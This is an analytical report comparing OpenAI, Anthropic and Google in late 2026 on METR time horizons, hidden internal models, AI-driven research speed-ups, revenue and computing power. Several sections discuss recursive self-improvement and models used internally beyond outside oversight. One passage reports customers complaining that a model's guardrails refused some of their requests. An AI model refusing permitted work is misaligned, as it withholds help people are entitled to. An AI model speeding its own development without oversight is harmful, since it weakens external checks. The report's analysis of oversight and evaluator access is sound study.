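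METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That seems a reasonable judgement, but it rests partly on OpenAI's figures, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. (METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

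### METR's November update

METR replaced these measurements on 20 November 2026 with a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

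If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about six months of progress, and Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. So Astra looks close to the trend, with no sign of an unusual jump by OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed between the two estimates. Horizons also moved when METR (2026) last enlarged its task set, in January, although most of the new values stayed within the old intervals. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates, which METR admits is a weakness.

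Faisal names two models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out in September, and he gives no time horizon for anything newer. METR's tests usually take at least one to two weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra became available only three days before the update. Time horizons therefore don't help much in deciding whether GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon was the best agent at the end of November.

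The update also tested judgement, which a computer can't easily mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. They found none good enough to use, but Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. He doesn't give Astra's result. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so even a clear difference between two models would be weak evidence about their general judgement.

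### OpenAI or Anthropic?

Other tests don't settle the order. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was ahead of OpenAI's Astra on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also leads the Artificial Analysis index, which rests mostly on agent tests, but only at the model's top setting. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results don't separate the two companies, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the institute's earlier trends. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls these two models its most capable released models for cyber security, but that compares them only with OpenAI's earlier models.

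Anthropic has a slight advantage in these results if command-line work and the composite index are weighted most heavily, but it is too small to outweigh the differences that harnesses and scoring rules make. METR also warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between types of task, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A company that is ahead in software could be behind in another kind of long task that nobody has measured as carefully.

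### Why 50% and 80% may give different leaders

METR publishes horizons at both success rates and finds very similar trends. That means the two horizons have grown at similar speeds. It doesn't guarantee that two models of the same age will be in the same order at both rates, because their curves can have different slopes. Here are two invented models:

| Model | 50% horizon | Steepness (β) | 80% horizon |
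|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 hours | 0.5 | 2.3 hours |
| B | 10 hours | 0.8 | 3.0 hours |

Model A leads in the length of tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, while Model B leads at 80%. Their success rates are equal, at 71%, on tasks of about four and a half hours. Model A can occasionally do very long tasks but is less dependable than Model B on shorter ones.

A customer who can easily check the result and try again may prefer Model A. Someone who leaves an agent alone with important files would probably choose Model B, and might want a success rate much higher than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

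The choice of success rate makes a large difference in real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we use the midpoints of these ranges, 3 and 6 hours, a logistic curve through the two points has a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The 80% figure is far from the two points, but Naam reaches a similar one, 16 minutes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, he puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours.

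Naam's figure for Google's internal work is about nine minutes. That doesn't show that OpenAI has better agents than Google, because the two companies' staff set different tasks, and a team that trusts its agents may give them harder ones.

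## Who leads on models that have not been released?

Nobody outside the companies can say which of them had the strongest unreleased model at the end of November 2026, and each company can see only its own. Anthropic has disclosed the most. METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. OpenAI and Google haven't published enough about their internal models for a comparison.

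### From training to release

A developer has a new model for weeks or months before its customers do. In that time, its staff test the model for faults and dangerous abilities, build safeguards and often start using it in their own research. A public ranking therefore compares models that companies finished some time ago, and each company may have held its model for a different length of time.

Anthropic gave up some of its commercial lead by holding Mythos back for about four months in 2026. The best score on Epoch's index usually rises by about five points in four months, and only two points separated first and second place in September, so a ranking of the products on sale that spring could easily have put the wrong company first. But Mythos was not a secret, and METR and the UK AI Security Institute both published results for the preview version in May, before the general release.

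The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three later models that METR found inside Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 was three to four months old and already had two successors. Fable 5.2 came out four days later and may be one of the three, but the codenames don't show which.

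The dates for OpenAI are vaguer. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it hadn't released. OpenAI had already used the model for a claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September, so the model was at least a few weeks old by then. The papers are evidence of unusual strength in mathematics, but we can't tell from them when training ended or how good the model is at other work.

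Some models never reach customers. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR found an unreleased Anthropic model from as early as 2022. A developer may also use a large model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Opus in-house and used it to produce training data and reward signals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month, Amodei denied that any larger model had been involved in training Sonnet. If the report was right, Anthropic's best model in 2024 appeared on no leaderboard, although customers got some of the benefit through Sonnet.

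### How the public order can reverse the real one

Suppose Lab A and Lab B reach the same level of ability. Lab A gets there first but spends longer on testing.

| Month | Lab A | Lab B | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the level | Two months behind | Neither model |
| 2 | Still testing | Reaches the level | Neither model |
| 3 | Still testing | Releases its model | Lab B in front |
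| 4 | Releases its model | Model already on sale | The two labs level |

Lab B leads in public by one month, although Lab A was ahead internally by two. The general rule is

A's public lead = A's internal lead − (A's holding time − B's holding time),

which here gives 2 − (4 − 1) = −1 month. The public order is the reverse of the internal one whenever the leader's extra holding time is longer than its internal lead. The top American companies are often only weeks apart on benchmarks, so an extra month or two of testing could be enough. By month 3, Lab A may also have trained something better than the model it is about to release.

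### Does an internal lead grow?

A company that uses its newest model for research may finish the next one sooner. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for the extreme case, in which an AI system fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "we are not there yet." But a model could extend its developer's lead long before then by writing code and running experiments for human researchers.

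Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, raised this possibility in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on internal deployment, in which an AI system is available only within the organisation that developed it. The report warned of a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company uses its best system for AI research, improves faster as a result and leaves its rivals behind.

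Whether the lead grows depends on whether we measure it in months or in index points. Suppose that Lab B is two months behind Lab A, that both have the same fixed staff and computing power, and that each better model speeds up research on the next. Lab B then takes each step two months after Lab A and just as fast, so the lag stays at two months however fast they go. But if progress speeds up from 15 index points a year to 30, the gap in points grows from 2.5 to 5. With very fast progress, a company two months behind could have a far weaker model.

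For the lag itself to grow, Lab A would need some further advantage, such as more computing power or greater skill in using AI for research. The lag could also shrink, because Lab B might learn from the models that Lab A releases. And if both labs keep adding chips, Lab B does each piece of work later, when it has more chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. The basic condition is

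ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> × ε<sub>3</sub> > 1.

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. ε<sub>1</sub> measures how the efficiency already achieved affects the rate of further improvement. ε<sub>2</sub> measures how efficiency affects the capability of models, and ε<sub>3</sub> measures how capability affects the rate at which developers find new improvements. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ε<sub>1</sub> has been well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The combined effect of ε<sub>2</sub> and ε<sub>3</sub> has to make up the difference. Progress could slow even at a company that had automated all its research if new ideas became scarce quickly enough.

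Cunningham and colleagues applied this to real models using Epoch's index. They calculated that each extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 9% gains multiply productivity by 2.4, while 15% gains multiply it by 4.0. If they are right, and staff and computing power stayed fixed, Lab A's two-month head start would be worth fewer and fewer points over time.

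Their estimate is rough, based on reported gains among engineers, and predates METR's November findings. They also find that the return has been rising. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) emphasises the difference between faster progress and self-sustaining progress. Its model has a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. A company can progress rapidly with a number below 1, for example by buying more chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

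### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

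The index is based on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. It also measures the share of work, so we can't directly infer speed from it. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together. The index does indicate that Anthropic's staff were handing over much more of their work by the summer.

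OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures for October, when its agents succeeded on only 35% of internal tasks of four to eight hours, unless the intern gets a lot of help. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

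We can't tell from these two claims who is ahead. Anthropic's index measures how much work its staff delegate, while OpenAI's milestone describes the hardest work a system can do. A company could reach the milestone and still delegate little, or delegate a lot of easy work without reaching it.

The public evidence for Google is weaker still. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement." He gave no figure in that remark.

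### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

The question matters because a doubling in research speed can cross one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

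The indicator is far too imprecise to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

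METR's own estimate comes from its separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The table combines figures from The Indian Express, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

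| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The newer unreleased models account for most of the difference between the first two rows. Anyone who had seen only Anthropic's released models would have underestimated how fast the company was progressing, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Neither explanation would mean that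 Anthropic's best internal model is ahead of OpenAI's.

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from scaling up training compute faster. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with other factors probably playing a part in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate. Under the policy's wording, however, the whole speed-up counts if automation is probably one of the causes. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because the interval starts at 1.5.

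Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Even a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

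METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for developers to train on and measure. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, in which a model has to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Tom's Hardware, which reports these figures, notes that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. But Anthropic didn't separate the gains due to AI's help from those due to more computing power, more data and human research. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could improve at narrow research benchmarks like this one without getting better at the wider range of economically valuable work.

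METR found no significant bottleneck to AI speeding up Anthropic's research further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's view. He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could well accelerate further. The evidence for a large speed-up at Anthropic is fairly good, but the evidence that it can sustain itself is weak. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so we can't say whether its rivals have accelerated less.

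### What outsiders can find out

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks and sometimes estimate how much AI is speeding up research. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. But a system card usually appears with the model, and by then the company may be using a better one.

Outside testers can see a model before release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing at that stage isn't enough to manage the risks. Crash tests protect people who buy cars, and a car does little harm before anyone drives it, but an AI model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. If a company tests only the models it plans to sell, outsiders may have no information about the ones it keeps.

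Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has only the first of three levels and needs permission to publish.

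Evaluators with this kind of access can check facts that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw when it originally planned to start training its next model, so nobody outside could check that it had moved the date. An evaluator could examine the schedule and the training records. But the companies choose their evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

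METR carried out its November assessment under a separate arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is sensible if the methods would help rivals, but it leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. Companies often have the strongest reason to withhold the evidence that would best show an internal lead.

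*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment, set rules for who may use a model in-house and for what, and share selected information with outsiders. For example, a company could share the date training ended and a score on an agreed test without revealing how it built the model. If evaluators ran the same test at every leading company in the same month, they could publish a ranking of the unreleased models.

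## Who leads in use and revenue?

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had the most users and Anthropic had the highest revenue. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI. Google's Gemini app had over a billion monthly users, but Google also builds its models into search, phones and office software, so it is hard to say how much revenue the models bring in.

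### Users, customers and output

Google and OpenAI count users over different periods. Anyone who opens the Gemini app once in a month counts as a monthly user, as 林 explains in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). OpenAI regularly publishes weekly users, which is a stricter count. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users on 3 June, about ten weeks before Google announced the same for Gemini, but OpenAI later declined to give an updated monthly figure. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are also monthly users, so its monthly total must be at least that high. Gemini's weekly total could be well below a billion.

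ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the two months to late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still giving the total as over 1.2 billion in early December. Growth had probably slowed, though a figure that round could leave out tens of millions of new users. All these counts come from the companies themselves.

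Outside estimates give the same order. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, put ChatGPT at 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October, Gemini at 24.2% and Claude at 11.5%. These shares leave out mobile apps, including much of Google's use through Android phones. For assistant apps, the research firm Sensor Tower put Gemini only slightly higher, at 27.7% at the end of May, and ChatGPT at 46.4%. Neither estimate covers Gemini in Gmail and Docs, or Google Search's AI Mode, which has over a billion monthly users.

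ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the quarter came to only about $8.50 per weekly user, including what businesses spent.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures for business customers that can't be compared. OpenAI counts users, and had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Anthropic counts companies by what they spend. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. A bank with 10,000 employees on ChatGPT could add 10,000 to OpenAI's figure, but would add only one to Anthropic's if they used Claude instead.

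Another measure is the volume of output. Image counts allow a rough comparison between the two largest assistants. ChatGPT's users create 1.5 billion images a week, and Gemini produces over 150 million a day, or a little more than a billion a week. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually charge businesses by the token. An agent that writes software all day can produce far more text than someone who asks a few questions, so a company with relatively few users could lead in tokens.

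### Booked revenue

The best figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and from later amendments. The annual accounts in a prospectus are audited, but Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that the 2026 figures are not.

OpenAI hasn't filed a prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 revenue public, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 is weaker evidence because The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes it to an unnamed person who knew what OpenAI had told its investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* adds that this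 was almost three times the revenue of a year earlier. The table's figures for OpenAI's earlier quarters are estimates based on the growth rates in that article.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion | Yes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | About $3.4 billion (estimate) | No |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $6.7 billion (estimate) | No |
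| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion | No |

In one year, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about 40% of OpenAI's to about 170%. Anthropic also lost far less in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million compared with OpenAI's $10.9 billion. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and the later loss came mostly from having to rent expensive computing power at short notice.

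Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI widened in the third quarter, from roughly $5 billion a quarter to $7 billion. Anthropic added about $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, while OpenAI added about $3.3 billion. Press reports described the quarter as a recovery for OpenAI and a slowdown for Anthropic, which is true of growth rates. Anthropic's fell from over 140% in the second quarter to 47%, slightly below OpenAI's.

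### Why run rates are hard to compare

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

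Both companies extrapolate from a very short period. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* describes the basic method as

run rate = revenue in the last four weeks × 13,

except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. An increase of $10 billion in the run rate therefore needs only about $770 million more revenue in four weeks. A single large order could account for part of that, and the formula would count it thirteen times. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic actually booked about $33 billion, less than half its September run rate.

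Comparing a run rate with booked revenue can expose a doubtful figure. Press reports in September put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. Blake (2026) says in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that this was later revised to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. On the formula above, a $70 billion run rate would mean OpenAI earned $5.4 billion in four weeks, more than half its revenue for the quarter. A $50 billion run rate needs $3.8 billion in those weeks, which is much easier to believe at the end of a quarter in which revenue grew by almost half.

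The companies also record sales through cloud partners differently. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the partner's fee as a cost. If a customer pays $100 for OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI books only its $20 share as revenue.

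Accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for Azure sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

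The difference in method is probably too small to explain Anthropic's lead. A source told Axios that subtracting the partners' fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. The prospectus suggests a larger effect, because fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year:

2.7 / 16.3 ≈ 17% of revenue.

Some of that may have gone to partners other than the three cloud companies. If the share was the same in the third quarter, Anthropic kept about $14.1 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's figure also includes the 20% share of revenue that it pays Microsoft.

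Counting every sale in full instead would add $4 to OpenAI's revenue for each $1 it now books from Azure. To match Anthropic, OpenAI would need to have booked about $1.7 billion from Azure in the quarter, which means that customers would have spent about $8.7 billion there. No published figure rules this out, but $8.7 billion would be nearly as much as OpenAI's entire reported revenue.

### When the best model doesn't win customers

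The company with the most users often doesn't have the highest-ranked model. Anthropic held or shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index through the summer, but ChatGPT still gained 200 million weekly users in the two months to late September. People who want help with a letter or a recipe have little reason to change assistants over a few points on tests of research and coding. Arena's voters, who judge ordinary conversations, barely distinguish between the top models.

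Revenue can also surge while a company keeps its best model off the market. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion between the first and second quarters, although it was holding Mythos back for most of that time. Businesses were paying for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which ran on models already on sale. Demand was so strong in the spring that the company ran short of computing power and had frequent outages, as Mint reports, so revenue at that point understated how much customers wanted to buy.

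Fable 5 then took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in June, but Anthropic's growth slowed. Some customers disliked the model's guardrails, which made it refuse certain requests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also mentions Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, a poor reception for several Opus models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out in September, so it can't explain much of the slowdown in a quarter that began in July. The other causes are plausible, but the revenue figures don't separate them from the effect of cheaper rivals.

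### Cheaper models

Businesses with large AI bills realised that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, so they began to use several models and increasingly gave some of the work to low-cost open-weight ones from China. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively over the same period. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two other models in its range and is meant for high-volume work such as processing invoices.

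A price war can pull apart the lead in output and the lead in revenue. For a company that charges by the token,

revenue = price per token × number of tokens.

If a company halves its price, customers have to use twice as many tokens for its revenue to stay the same. If use rose by only 60%, the company would report record output but 20% less revenue. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, so greater use, or sales of more expensive products, must have more than made up for its price cuts. Its run rate was flat in October and November, which is less encouraging.

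Open-weight models widen this gap. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a month on a leading American model, then moves half the work to an open model at a tenth of the price. Its monthly bill falls to $55,000. The open model now does half the work but accounts for only about 9% of the new bill, and that money may go to whichever company runs the model rather than to its Chinese developer. Revenue therefore understates how widely people use open models.

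Anthropic's revenue is particularly exposed to lower prices. Business customers who pay by usage brought in roughly 80% of it in the first half of the year (Kahn and Herrera, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), and Anthropic lists having to cut token prices as a risk. So far, growth in use has far exceeded any loss to cheaper alternatives.

### What keeps customers, and how fast they can leave

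Distribution gives Google a lasting advantage. People come across Gemini in Search, Android, Chrome and Google's office software, Workspace, without downloading anything. Even so, Gemini's share of web visits fell from about 27.8% in May to 24.2% in October. OpenAI depends more on habit, since people have to choose to open ChatGPT.

Anthropic reaches many of its business customers through cloud providers that compete with it. Buying through them saves customers from setting up a new supplier, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the providers could favour their own models. That would matter most in Google's case, because it sells Gemini as well as Claude.

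Integration also makes customers slower to leave. A company that has built an agent around Claude has to rewrite the agent's instructions, adapt the harness and repeat its tests before it can rely on another model. For simpler work, switching can be very quick. A developer who uses a service such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one account, may only need to change the model's name in the code.

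Long contracts protect only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned. That equals just over eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate, and some of it is due over several years. Anthropic is now offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years, which would make its revenue more secure but reduce what it earns per token.

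Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Its five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that another 5–7% came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers. If so, a small part of Anthropic's lead in revenue came from sales that helped competitors narrow its lead in capability.

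Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. This means that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900 as a group, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. That is strong evidence that customers hadn't left en masse by September. It doesn't rule out a shift towards rivals, because a customer who increased spending on Claude ninefold may have increased spending on OpenAI's models even more.

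Similarly, the web figures don't measure switching between assistants. Claude's share of visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year, but the new visits may have come from people who had never used an assistant, or who now use two. To measure switching, we would need to follow the same customers' spending on several developers from month to month.

Customers move quickly from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic disclosed that versions released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue (OnlyCFO, *Anthropic's S-1*). Most of those customers were presumably upgrading from older Anthropic models, so the figure doesn't measure switching between companies. But a business that can replace one Claude model with another within six months has already done some of the testing it would need to try a rival's model.

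## Who leads in computing power?

OpenAI probably had the most computing power of any AI developer at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind close behind. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI but has been adding capacity faster, and the two may be nearly level by the end of 2026. This ranking covers the chips a company can use now. A company can also lead in the capacity it has contracted for later years, the computation it uses for its largest training run, or the computing power it has left for research after serving its customers.

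### Chips in use now

Developers use different chips and rarely say how many they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares them by converting every chip into a number of H100s, an Nvidia model, according to its peak speed. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications and doesn't show how well a company uses it.)

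The estimate for Anthropic starts from electrical power. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a central figure of 1,377 megawatts and estimates that Anthropic's mix of chips provides 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

1,377 × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

A total of over a million H100-equivalents is plausible for Anthropic, although a rival's memo is a weak basis for an estimate. Epoch's separate study of two Amazon sites suggests that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 there alone, and the company also rented many chips elsewhere.

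The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column adds later news.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Plans to spend $50 billion on compute, about triple the 2025 figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from SpaceX from October |
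| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Large cloud contracts due to start |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | About 1.1 million by the middle of the year |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google as a whole owns far more than both, around 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But it rents many of these chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and needs others for products such as advertising. Epoch guesses that DeepMind gets 46% of the chips Google has running, though the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. OpenAI's lead over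 Anthropic at the end of 2025 is much more certain.

These figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier. Epoch hasn't published a formal estimate for the end of 2026, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then.

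### More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model

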